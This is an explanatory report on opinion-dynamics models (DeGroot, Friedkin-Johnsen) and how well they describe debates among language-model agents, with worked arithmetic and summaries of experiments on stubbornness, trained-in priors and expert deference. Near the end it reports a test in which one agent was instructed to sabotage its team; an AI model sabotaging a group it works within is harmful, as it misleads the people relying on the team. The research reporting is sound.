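A random walk through the group gives the same shares. The walk starts at agent i. At each agent k it reaches, it stops with probability θ_k and otherwise moves to an agent chosen at random according to agent k's influence weights. The probability that it stops at agent j is the share of agent j's initial belief in agent i's final belief. Agents with θ = 0 pass on the beliefs of others, but their own initial beliefs have no share. Google's original PageRank formula for ranking web pages is a special case in which every page has the equivalent of θ = 0.15.

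The beliefs settle as long as every agent either is somewhat stubborn or listens, directly or through others, to an agent that is. *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* (Wang, Xing and Johansson, 2024) also studies large networks with random links. If the stubborn agents have enough links to the rest, the final beliefs are close to those in an averaged version of the network, so the exact pattern of links matters little.

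Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply the model to groups of language models and add attachment to the current belief. After giving weight θ to its initial belief, an agent gives a fraction α of the remaining weight to its current belief and the rest to its peers. Solving for the final beliefs shows that such an agent ends where an agent without the extra attachment would end if its stubbornness were

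θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − α)].

With θ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, this is one third. If θ is 0, it is also 0 for any α below 1. In that case, attachment to the current belief can delay agreement and give an agent more influence over the agreed opinion, but it cannot keep the group divided.

### Why beliefs stay within their starting range

In both models, every new belief is a weighted average of earlier beliefs, so no belief can leave the range of the initial ones. If three agents start by giving the right answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, averaging cannot bring any of them above 0.4. If every agent initially gives an answer probability zero, its probability stays at zero.

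In the DeGroot model, the gap between the highest and lowest beliefs also never widens between rounds, even if the influence weights change every round. With stubborn agents the gap can widen after narrowing, though never beyond the initial range. Suppose two agents start at 1 and 0, have θ = 0.5 and read only each other. After one round both are at 0.5. After two rounds they are at 0.75 and 0.25, because each still gives weight to its initial belief, and they settle at 2/3 and 1/3.

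The final beliefs fall within a narrower range, between the lowest and highest initial beliefs of the agents that have some stubbornness. The other agents' initial beliefs have no effect on the final ones. If the only agents with θ above 0 start at 0.3 and 0.5, every agent ends between those values, even if all the others started at 0.9.

The bound makes the models easy to test, and many of Pokharel and Dantu's runs broke it. A trained-in prior could cause this, but so could new reasoning or an agent that moves away from a peer's belief, which corresponds to a negative influence weight.

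### Influence in proportion to stubbornness

The matrix formula becomes very simple when every agent gives the same weight, 1/n, to each of the n agents, including itself. The derivation and examples below are arithmetic done for this report, but the proof of one theorem in *Intransigence or compromise* contains the same formula.

Let m be the average of the final beliefs. Every agent hears the same average, so its final belief is

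x_i = θ_i s_i + (1 − θ_i)m.

Adding this up over all agents gives nm = Σθ_i s_i + nm − mΣθ_i. The term nm cancels, leaving

m = Σθ_i s_i / Σθ_i,

provided that at least one agent has some stubbornness. The final average is thus an average of the initial beliefs weighted by stubbornness, and agent i's share is θ_i/Σθ_i. An agent that is four times as stubborn as another has four times the influence, whether or not it knows more.

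Suppose four agents give the right answer probability 0.8 and have θ = 0.2, and a fifth gives it 0.1 and has θ = 0.8. The final average is

(4 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (4 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.72/1.6 = 0.45.

The fifth agent has a share of one half. The table compares this case with other levels of stubbornness, using the same initial beliefs.

| θ of the four | θ of the fifth | Final belief of the four | Final belief of the fifth | Final average |
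|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The outcome is 0.45 or 0.76, depending on whether the stubborn agents are right. In the last row, the fully stubborn fifth agent alone determines the outcome because the others have no attachment to their initial beliefs.

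The average belief and the majority vote can favor different answers. In the first row, the average is below one half, but the four agents are slightly above it. If there are two possible answers and each agent states the one it finds more likely, the group votes four to one for the right answer. If the fifth agent's stubbornness rises above about 0.92, the four also fall below one half and all five agents vote for the wrong answer.

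Whether agents count their own current belief in the average makes little difference to the result. If each agent gives equal weight to the other four and none to its own current belief, the final average in the main example is 0.43 instead of 0.45.

A larger group dilutes the influence of one stubborn agent, as long as the others are at least somewhat stubborn. With one agent at θ = 0.8 and the other n − 1 at θ = 0.2, the stubborn agent's share of the influence is 4/(n + 3). It falls from 50% in a group of five to 17% in a group of 20 and 4% in a group of 100. Golub and Jackson's reasoning about weighted averages also applies, so independent errors cancel out as the group grows. If the others have θ = 0, the stubborn agent's share is 100% in a group of any size.

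### What equal stubbornness changes

If all agents have the same θ above 0, it cancels out of the formula and the final average equals the initial one. In the example, that average is 0.66 whether everyone has θ = 0.2 or θ = 0.8. Multiplying unequal values of θ by a common factor also leaves the final average unchanged. With θ = 0.1 for the four agents and 0.4 for the fifth, it is still 0.45.

When all agents are equally stubborn, their shared level of stubbornness does affect how much disagreement remains. The final difference between any two agents is θ times their initial difference. The four agents and the fifth start 0.7 apart and end 0.14 apart if everyone has θ = 0.2, or 0.56 apart if everyone has θ = 0.8. The fifth agent finishes above one half when θ = 0.2, and so changes to the right answer, but it keeps the wrong one when θ = 0.8.

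Mean stubbornness also affects how fast the group settles. With equal influence weights, each round multiplies the distance between the average opinion and its final value by 1 minus the mean stubbornness. The mean in the main example is 0.32, so each round leaves 68% of the distance. After three rounds the average has fallen from 0.66 to only 0.52, still well above its final value of 0.45. When the fifth agent is fully stubborn and the others have θ = 0, the average after three rounds is 0.39, far from its final value of 0.1. Debates usually last only a few rounds, so the final values can exaggerate the effect of stubbornness in practice.

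In networks where some agents receive more attention than others, even equal stubbornness can change the average. In the line of three agents, the middle agent's share of the final average is close to 3/7, or 43%, when all three have a very small θ. Its share is 38% when θ = 0.5 for all three, and one third when they are fully stubborn and nobody listens to anyone. Uniform stubbornness partly protects a group from a central agent's error, but it also reduces the benefit when that agent is the best informed.

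The timing of stubbornness also matters. *Intransigence or compromise* models a series of discussions, each starting from the final beliefs of the previous one. The agents vote after each discussion, and any agent whose belief is too far from the median is fully stubborn in the next one. In one example, one agent starts at 1, four start at 0, and agents willing to compromise have θ = 0.1. If all five are always willing to compromise, they eventually agree on 0.2, the plain average. With the voting rule, they eventually agree on 5/7, or about 0.71.

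The stubbornness-weighted average explains this number. The lone agent starts far from the median, so it is fully stubborn in the opening discussion and has 1/(1 + 4 × 0.1) = 5/7 of the total weight. By the end of that discussion, the others have moved to 0.64, close enough for the lone agent to start compromising. All five are then equally stubborn, so further discussion removes their remaining disagreement but leaves the average at 5/7.

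## How well these equations describe groups of language models

Several teams have recorded discussions among language models and tested whether the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models reproduce them. Abedini and colleagues used questions with right answers, as did Pokharel and Dantu. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine and colleagues) and *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) used contested topics. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used questions about a person who does not exist.

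| Study | Question | Agents | Network | Rounds | Measure of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abedini and colleagues | Everyday reasoning and choice of software tools, as multiple choice | 4, 6 or 8, including one that defends a wrong answer | Star or complete | 10 | Probabilities that the agents report |
| Pokharel and Dantu | Which of 42 diseases fits a list of symptoms | 3 | Ring in which each agent reads one other | 5 | Probabilities that the agents report |
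| Probine and colleagues | Climate change, vaccines, gun control | 30 | Random | About 10 | Similarity of each post to a text for and a text against |
| Yazici and colleagues | Eight topics, such as bitcoin and veganism | 20 | Mostly random, some ring or complete | 80 | Score from a separate language model |
| He and colleagues | "What kind of person is Noah?" | 5 | Complete | 20 | Score from a program that rates sentiment |

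In a complete network every agent reads all the others, and in a star the agents communicate only through a central one.

Researchers fit a model by choosing the stubbornness values and influence weights that bring its predicted beliefs closest to the recorded ones. A common measure of fit is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average recorded belief, and negative for worse predictions.

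### Why one test finds a close fit and another finds almost none

Abedini and colleagues gave one agent a random wrong answer and told it to keep defending that answer. When fitted to all ten rounds, the Friedkin-Johnsen model had an R² of 0.85 to 0.98 across six language models and two question sets. When fitted only through round seven, it predicted the last three rounds with an R² of 0.77 to 0.97. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B were the most predictable, and Ministral-3-14B was the least. Refitting after each new round raised the scores slightly, which suggests that stubbornness or influence weights shift during a discussion.

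Pokharel and Dantu fitted both classical models to groups without a planted agent. On runs they had left out of the fit, the average R² was only 0.04 to 0.13.

The main reason for the gap is that Abedini and colleagues scored the beliefs themselves, while Pokharel and Dantu scored the changes from one round to the next. Beliefs can differ a lot between agents and between answers while changing little from round to round. Suppose four beliefs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 move to 0.12, 0.28, 0.68 and 0.92. A forecast of no change has an R² of 0.996 for the beliefs and 0 for the changes.

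Pokharel and Dantu report both scores for one case, in which Llama-3.1-70B agents diagnosed COVID. Their own model, which adds a hidden anchor to each agent, scored 0.98 to 0.99 for the beliefs and between −0.76 and 0.22 for the changes on the left-out runs. With 42 possible diseases, most probabilities are close to zero in every round, so a high score for the beliefs is easy to get.

The two tests on unseen data also differ in difficulty. Abedini and colleagues predicted the end of a discussion from its earlier rounds. They note that beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so there may have been little left to predict. Pokharel and Dantu had to predict one run from two others of the same case.

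The planted agent probably also improves the fit, because it holds one belief while the others drift towards it, and the Friedkin-Johnsen model describes this kind of movement well. Without such an agent, more of the change in beliefs may come from the random choice of words, which no equation for beliefs could predict.

The two results are therefore compatible. The Friedkin-Johnsen model gives a good summary of what agents believe when one agent exerts strong influence in a fixed direction, but a high R² for beliefs is weak evidence that the model explains why those beliefs change.

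*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), a theoretical paper inspired by *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describes a group's final answer as a weighted average of the agents' initial beliefs. The weights depend on the question, so different agents could have the most influence on different questions. This description can only be accurate if the final beliefs stay within the range of the initial ones.

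### Agreement on an opinion that averaging does not predict

In experiments by Yazici and colleagues, 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash usually came to agree, as the DeGroot model predicts, but often on a different opinion than predicted. The model's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.32 on an opinion scale from 0 to 1. They put the final opinions in the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

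The subject mattered more than the starting opinions. Among groups that began with a large majority on one side, those against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while those in favour could still turn against it. The pattern was reversed for veganism, where groups in favour tended to stay in favour and groups against it could still change sides.

The DeGroot model did predict how quickly the agents came to agree. In that model, the number of rounds in which disagreement halves is about

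ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|),

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of influence weights. Its size is between 0 and 1, and it is larger when opinions take longer to spread through the network. At λ₂ = 0.9 the halving time is 6.6 rounds. The measured times closely matched the formula.

A weak pull in the same direction on every agent could explain both findings. If each agent gives 2% of its weight in every round to a fixed opinion, the halving time at λ₂ = 0.9 shortens only slightly, to 5.5 rounds. After 80 rounds, however, the initial opinions have only 20% of the weight in the consensus. The network can therefore determine how fast the agents agree but have little effect on the opinion they reach.

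### Adding the trained-in prior to the equation

Probine and colleagues tested this idea by adding a term to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Let u be the opinion towards which the model pulls its agents, and let φ be the weight of that pull. If all agents have the same θ, φ and u, the rule becomes

x_i(t + 1) = θs_i + φu + (1 − θ − φ) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

At each agent, the random walk from the previous section now stops at that agent's initial belief with probability θ, stops at u with probability φ, and otherwise moves on. It therefore ends at u with probability φ/(θ + φ), which is the share of u in every agent's final belief, whatever the network. The initial beliefs make up the rest. With θ = 0.1 and φ = 0.3, the trained-in prior makes up 75% of every agent's final belief.

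On new runs, the extra term reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81 to 88% for Llama 3.1 and 56 to 66% for Qwen3. Gemma 3 fell in between, except on climate change, where the error rose slightly because the model without the term already fitted well. The term did little to improve predictions of how widely opinions were spread.

Attachment to initial opinions had little effect in these fits. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicted almost as well as the DeGroot model, and the fitted θ never exceeded 0.04, while φ ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. By the formula above, the trained-in prior makes up 88 to 100% of the final opinion. The low θ is surprising because the prompts kept reminding the agents of their assigned stance.

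Peer influence varied more. Llama 3.1 agents gave their neighbours less than 4% of the weight on every topic, while Qwen3 agents discussing vaccines gave theirs 17%. In many cases, the equations predicted the outcome about as well without any influence between agents. Giving each link its own influence weight improved predictions on new runs little or not at all.

Probine and colleagues caution that the fitted u can include effects of the prompts and of the method for scoring opinions, as well as a trained-in prior. They scored an agent's starting opinion from its instructions and its later opinions from its posts, so part of the early shift could come from the difference between these two kinds of text.

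Pokharel and Dantu used a similar equation but gave each agent its own u, which they call an anchor and estimated separately for each disease. The pull was almost equally strong in all three models, at 0.34 to 0.36 per round, but its direction differed. In Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated anchors were more than 0.10 outside the range of the initial beliefs in 92% of runs, compared with 37% for Qwen3-32B and 48% for gpt-oss-20b.

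For Llama, adding the anchors raised the R² for changes in held-out runs from about 0.05 to 0.44. For Qwen, R² stayed around 0.1. For gpt-oss, it fell to −0.94, mostly because of one disease, without which it would have been about 0. The estimates of individual agents' anchors were also very uncertain because each run had only five rounds of change.

If trained-in priors cause much of the misfit, the classical models should do better on a subject the agents know nothing about. He et al. chose the imaginary Noah for this reason. They started five copies of a language model with stances ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. Of the five language models they tested, all except Mistral Large broadly followed the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The average θ was between 0.02 and 0.18.

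The fits support the explanation only weakly. Each one estimated 25 free parameters from 95 observed updates, and He and colleagues did not test the fits on new discussions. They also kept each agent's initial opinion in its prompt, which encourages the attachment to initial opinions that the equations assume.

The individual influence weights look even less reliable. In a group of all five models, DeepSeek V3's estimated weight on Qwen2.5 was 0.76 in one run and 0 in another run where the prompts also contained the initial opinions.

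### What messages do to beliefs

Groups can also drift on an invented topic if the agents' messages distort their beliefs. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents discuss whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep to its roads. They stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model turned this number into a short comment, then converted the comment back into a number for the listeners. A fixed rule updated the listeners' beliefs.

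The rule is a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, so the experiment cannot show whether language models follow that model on their own. It isolates the effect of communicating beliefs in words.

The comments conveyed beliefs quite faithfully. The correlation between the speaker's belief and the number that listeners received was 0.94 to 0.97. Even so, small distortions added up when the agents were very pliable, with a θ equivalent to about 0.03. All these groups started with an average belief of 0.50 in the railway:

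| Model | Typical distortion | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Exaggerates both sides | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Exaggerates both sides | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exaggerates support for roads | 0.15 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Shifts every stance towards roads | 0.01 |

Errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out with the two GPT models, but with the other two models, nearly every round pushed the group in the same direction.

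A simple calculation shows why stubbornness protects against this. Suppose every belief reaches the listeners lowered by d, and all agents have the same θ and read everyone equally. The final average is then the initial average minus

d(1 − θ)/θ,

as long as the beliefs stay above 0. With an initial average of 0.50 and d = 0.03, the group ends at 0.47 if θ = 0.5 and at 0.23 if θ = 0.1. If θ = 0, the average falls by 0.03 in every round until it reaches zero.

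Akbar and colleagues saw this protection when they placed stubborn agents, with a θ equivalent to about 0.83, at both extremes and more pliable agents between them. The final beliefs then matched the Friedkin-Johnsen predictions with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99 for all four models. The distortions did not accumulate because the stubborn agents were pulled back to their initial beliefs.

A one-sided distortion and a trained-in prior can look the same in recorded opinions, because both pull a group in the same direction wherever it starts. A reflection control, in which the same agents revise their opinions alone, can separate their own drift from the effects of communication. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) paired each of 108 ten-round discussions with a reflection control in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, using 25 agents, four contested topics and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

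The agents lost an average of 44% of the variance in their opinions even when alone, almost all of it in the first revision. In groups they lost 70 to 86%, depending on the network. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the groups' entire loss to discussion, even though the agents lost more than half as much without it.

Discussion also changed the direction of the drift. On a scale where neutral is 0 and the strongest stance is 1, the agents started at an average distance of 0.70 from neutral. They moved to 0.60 when alone and to 0.78 in groups. In 53 of the 108 discussions, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side.

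Neither averaging nor a constant pull explains this. If agents share the same θ and φ and read everyone equally, the equation predicts that discussion will only draw their beliefs together around the average they would have reached alone, without making them more extreme on average. The agents in Fadel and colleagues' experiment seem to have pushed one another further in a shared direction, so a full model would also need a term for reinforcement.

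### Ending more right, or more wrong, than any member began

A trained-in prior can move agents' beliefs outside their starting range. Suppose three agents start with beliefs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the right answer and give everyone's beliefs equal weight, with θ = 0.1, φ = 0.3 and u = 0.9. They settle at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76, so all three now favour the right answer, although none did at the start.

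The same mechanism can make every agent wrong even when all of them start out right. If the agents begin at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 but u is 0.1, they settle at 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26.

Both kinds of movement occur in practice. In one run of the COVID case, the probability that the Llama agents gave to the right diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's initial belief. An agent's belief in the right disease exceeded the initial range by more than 0.10 in 77% of all the Llama diagnosis runs and in about a quarter of those for the other two models.

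*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested how eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters revise their beliefs about true, false and uncertain claims. It calculated each belief from the probabilities the model gave to every possible two-digit answer, which avoids the noise of random sampling. After an agent read one peer's opinion, its new belief fell outside the range between its old belief and the peer's in 22 to 68% of cases, depending on the model.

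In seven of the eight models, most of these departures did not go against the direction the model drifted without peer input, so a trained-in prior could account for many of them. But when a model and its peer clearly disagreed, 5 to 24% of updates moved away from the peer's opinion, and some of those may need a different explanation, such as a negative influence weight.

Dhayalkar then had groups of 12 agents discuss some of the claims for eight rounds. On false claims, the final average belief was 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.35 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. The result differed by at most 0.11 between networks using the same model, but by up to 0.82 between models. The DeGroot model predicted single updates reasonably well but often predicted the wrong final belief for the group, because small errors in the same direction add up.

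A single constant pull is still too simple to describe these groups. In one-to-one exchanges, Qwen2.5-7B's belief in false claims fell slightly, by 0.025 on average, yet groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents came to believe them. The one-to-one exchanges covered more claims and several ways of wording a message, so the averages are not fully comparable. Still, the results show that a designer cannot predict a group's final beliefs from one average change in belief.

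The size of the effect in ordinary debate is also uncertain. In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned the starting opinions, so agents could start far from the model's own view and drift back towards it. In a debate, the first answers already reflect the model's training, so this drift may be weaker. It still occurred in the diagnosis runs, where the agents formed their own first answers.

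A trained-in prior also changes the effect of stubbornness. Once agents are pulled towards u, the average belief depends on θ even when all agents are equally stubborn, because a higher θ gives the initial beliefs more weight. In the examples above, raising θ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the final average from 0.75 to 0.53 when the prior is right, and raises it from 0.25 to 0.48 when the prior is wrong.

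The overall level of stubbornness can therefore affect accuracy even when all agents are equally stubborn. Whether more stubbornness helps depends on whether the model's pull on a given question is towards the right answer, and a large shift in beliefs doesn't show that it is. Llama's beliefs moved the most in the diagnosis runs, but its groups ended on the right disease only 43% of the time, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

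## When stubbornness raises a group's accuracy

In the basic model, without a trained-in prior, stubbornness gives an agent influence whether or not the agent is right. Rewriting the stubbornness-weighted average shows when that influence helps. As before, every agent weights all agents equally, and s_i is now agent i's initial belief in the right answer.

### The covariance between stubbornness and being right

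The covariance of θ and s is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the agents that believe more strongly in the right answer also tend to be more stubborn. The average of the products θ_i s_i is therefore mean(θ) × mean(s) + Cov(θ, s), and dividing this by mean(θ) gives the final average:

m = mean(s) + Cov(θ, s)/mean(θ).

The first term is the plain average of the initial beliefs, which the group could have had without discussion. The second term is the whole effect of stubbornness on the average.

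In the earlier example, four agents have a belief of 0.8 and stubbornness θ = 0.2, and the fifth has a belief of 0.1 and θ = 0.8. Mean stubbornness is 0.32 and mean belief is 0.66. The product of stubbornness and belief averages 0.144, so their covariance is 0.144 − 0.32 × 0.66 = −0.067. Dividing the covariance by mean stubbornness gives −0.21, so the final average belief is 0.66 − 0.21 = 0.45.

If the four agents have θ = 0.8 and the fifth has θ = 0.2, the covariance is +0.067, the same size as before. But the gain is only 0.10, because mean stubbornness is now 0.68. Mean stubbornness affects the size of the shift but not its direction. Adding 0.2 to every agent's stubbornness in the original example leaves the covariance unchanged and raises the mean to 0.52. The loss shrinks to 0.13, and the group ends at 0.53 instead of 0.45.

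The second term also equals

r × [sd(θ)/mean(θ)] × sd(s),

where r is the correlation between stubbornness and belief, and sd is the standard deviation. Stubbornness therefore has a large effect on the average only if agents differ both in how stubborn they are and in what they believe at the start.

A positive covariance does not guarantee a better vote. Suppose there are two possible answers, and three agents assign the right one a probability of 0.6 and have θ = 0.3, while two assign it 0.1 and have θ = 0.2. Discussion raises the average belief in the right answer from 0.40 to 0.45. But the three agents that were right fall to 0.49, so a three-to-two vote for the right answer becomes a unanimous vote for the wrong one. Those three would have to be more stubborn to keep the majority.

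### Fewer voices count

When stubbornness is unequal, the final average depends more heavily on some agents, so less of their error cancels out. If the agents' initial errors are independent and equally large, the final average is only as precise as a plain average of

(Σθ_i)²/Σθ_i²

estimates. In the five-agent example this is 1.6²/0.8 = 3.2. The group has five agents, but only 3.2 effective voices.

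The formula also equals n/(1 + c²), where c is sd(θ)/mean(θ), the same ratio that appears in the covariance term. Larger differences in stubbornness therefore increase both the possible gain and the loss.

Whether stubbornness raises the group's accuracy depends on how much more accurate the stubborn agent is than the others. Suppose five agents estimate a quantity, their errors average to zero, and the fifth is again four times as stubborn as each of the others. The table gives the variance of the error in the final average, so lower is better.

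| Error variance of the four | Error variance of the fifth | All equally stubborn | Fifth four times as stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.32 | 1.06 |

In the first row, the stubborn agent's estimate is four times as precise as the others', so four times the stubbornness is optimal. In the second row, the agents are equally good, and unequal stubbornness raises the group's error variance by 56%. The fifth agent's extra stubbornness helps only if its error variance is below about 46% of the others', so a slight advantage in accuracy does not justify that much extra influence.

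### Groups of people

In experiments on people, social influence has made some groups no more accurate and has helped others because their accurate members held firm. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. The students estimated six facts, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and earned money for being close. They answered each question five times. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing from the others, depending on the question.

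Seeing other people's estimates made the students' own estimates much less varied but didn't significantly reduce the group's error. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates, yet the students became more confident. Their increased agreement was therefore not a good reason to trust their estimates more.

A group's estimates can become less varied without their average becoming less accurate. For any set of estimates, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140, which average 110. If they change their guesses to 100 and 120, the average is still 110, but their average squared error falls from 1,000 to 200. So in groups like those Lorenz and colleagues studied, where the variance falls and the group's error stays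 the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average.

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes an experiment in which the average itself improved. Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Of these, 1,040 worked in networks of 40 and saw their neighbours' average estimate before each of two revisions. The other 320 revised alone, as the human equivalent of a reflection control.

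In the 13 networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43%, the average individual error by 23%, and the error of the group's mean by 10%. People who revised alone reduced their individual error by only 3%, and their group means did not improve significantly.

The group mean improved because accurate people changed their estimates less. This is partly because accurate people often start close to their neighbours' average, but the correlation between a person's initial error and the size of their revision was still 0.25 after Becker controlled for that distance. As the covariance formula would suggest, the error of the group mean fell further on questions where this relationship was stronger, with a correlation of −0.71 across 59 group estimates.

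In Becker's model, people are attached to their current estimate instead of their initial one, but the logic is similar. If a person keeps weight a on their current estimate and everyone has equally many neighbours, that person's share of the eventual consensus is proportional to 1/(1 − a), so keeping 75% instead of 50% doubles it.

A person's central position in the network could outweigh this advantage. In each of another 13 networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than the rest. The group's error fell by 43% when that person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose when it pulled the group away. The group's improvement was no longer significantly related to whether accurate people revised less.

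Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues studied too few groups to detect a gain. Differences in starting estimates may also explain some of the disagreement between such studies. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced earlier experimental results in a simulation and concluded that influence could help or hurt depending on how varied and accurate the group was at the start. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a central person depended on how the initial estimates were distributed.

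If accurate people resist influence, an organiser could use resistance to find them. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) proposed this in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* for groups whose members mostly err in the same direction, where discussion draws people closer to a wrong value. They suggested letting people influence one another, then using the differences in how they respond to improve the group's estimate. This method doesn't require a record of who was right before, but, like the formula, it requires firmer people to be more accurate. In the five-agent example, selecting the most stubborn agent would select the one that is wrong.

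That relationship can fail even on questions with a clear method of solution. *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (Friedkin and Bullo, 2017) applied a mathematical model of interpersonal influence to the mixed results of classic experiments on such questions. *The Dynamics of Opinion* (Medina, 2017) reports Friedkin's explanation that people who know a topic well are hard to sway, but that charisma or authority can outweigh expertise. Whether a group adopts the true answer therefore depends on how much influence the people who hold it have over the others.

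It also matters whether a question tends to make people confidently wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* calls such questions "tricky" and distinguishes them from merely difficult ones. In its experiments, a group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, and most of the learning came from people who admitted they were undecided. On a tricky question, the firmest members are likely to be wrong, which makes the covariance negative.

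People may also give an expert too little weight even when they have plenty of evidence about who is better. Big Think's *To Protect Team Cohesion, We Treat All Opinions Equally* describes an experiment in which pairs of people had to find a target and agree on the answer over 256 trials. The less accurate partner tended to overrate their own view, and the more accurate partner underrated theirs. Neither a wider gap in accuracy nor cash rewards for accurate decisions removed this bias.

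### Whether language models that are right hold on harder

Language models that are right do seem to hold on slightly harder. The clearest comparison comes from Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*. Three copies of a model, each playing a different medical specialist, answered exam questions alone. Each then read a short report on all three analyses and answered again. When the first answers split two to one, the dissenting agent adopted the majority's answer at these rates:

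| Model | Exam | Dissenter was right | Dissenter was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | US | 71.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | US | 61.6% | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | US | 59.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Vietnamese | 69.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Vietnamese | 59.7% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vietnamese | 59.7% | 63.0% |

In every row, the dissenter gave in less often when it was right than when it was wrong, but in five of the six rows the difference was at most 7 points. Most dissenters that were right still gave in. Hao and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

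Consultation barely changed accuracy on these split questions. Final answers ranged from 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the initial majority to 1.6 points more accurate. A lone dissenter that gives way leaves the majority answer unchanged. To change that answer, it would have to hold firm and persuade one of the other two agents.

When a dissenting agent keeps its answer, the disagreement can still be a sign that the majority may be wrong. Nguyen Van and colleagues measured how well agreement among agents identified wrong answers, using the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement than a randomly chosen right one. Ties counted as half, so 50% would mean that agreement was uninformative. This probability fell from 62–69% before consultation to 54–57% afterwards.

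They then simulated the dissenters' decisions. The measure was again only 54 to 57% when correct and incorrect dissenters gave way at the same rate, but 61 to 68% when only incorrect dissenters did, although the agents were unanimous about as often in both cases. If the correct dissenters had held firm, they would therefore have preserved nearly all of the warning.

The covariance formula compares agents on the same question, so the relationship need not be stronger just because models conform more on harder tasks, where they are also more likely to be wrong. If all the agents are copies of one model, a hard question can make all of them more pliable, including any that are right. This lowers their mean stubbornness but gives the right ones no advantage. For the same reason, a model's confidence may predict which questions it gets right without indicating which of its copies to trust on a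 given question. Confidence was also a poor guide in Hu and Qu's experiments.

### Teams that average away their expert

A group could make up for weak self-confidence if the other agents recognised an expert and deferred to it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with teams of four agents that talked for four rounds and then voted.

The first tests were exercises designed for human teams, such as ranking 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. The agents were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. One agent, the expert, received the information behind the correct ranking. Across three exercises, the team's error was 56 to 99% larger than the expert's. When the prompts named the expert and urged the others to defer, the team's error was still 59 to 82% larger. Earlier research found that human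 teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

A possible explanation comes from the agents' conversations, which Pappu and colleagues labeled using another model. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample. In two of the exercises, teams fell further short of the expert when non-experts proposed compromises more often (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69) and when the expert accommodated the others more often (0.58 and 0.61). Teams did better when non-experts deferred. The trends in the third exercise were similar but not statistically significant. These are only correlations, and an expert may give more ground because its team is already resisting it.

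Larger teams fell further short of their expert, which fits the averaging model, since one stubborn agent has less influence in a larger group. This dilution can also protect a team from a harmful agent. When one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the group, the team's results were hardly worse.

Pappu and colleagues also gave 100 questions from each of five standard tests to teams of different models, including some of the strongest of 2025. Here the expert on each question was a model that had answered it correctly, so the expert could change from one question to the next. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

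| Test | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion with expert named | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
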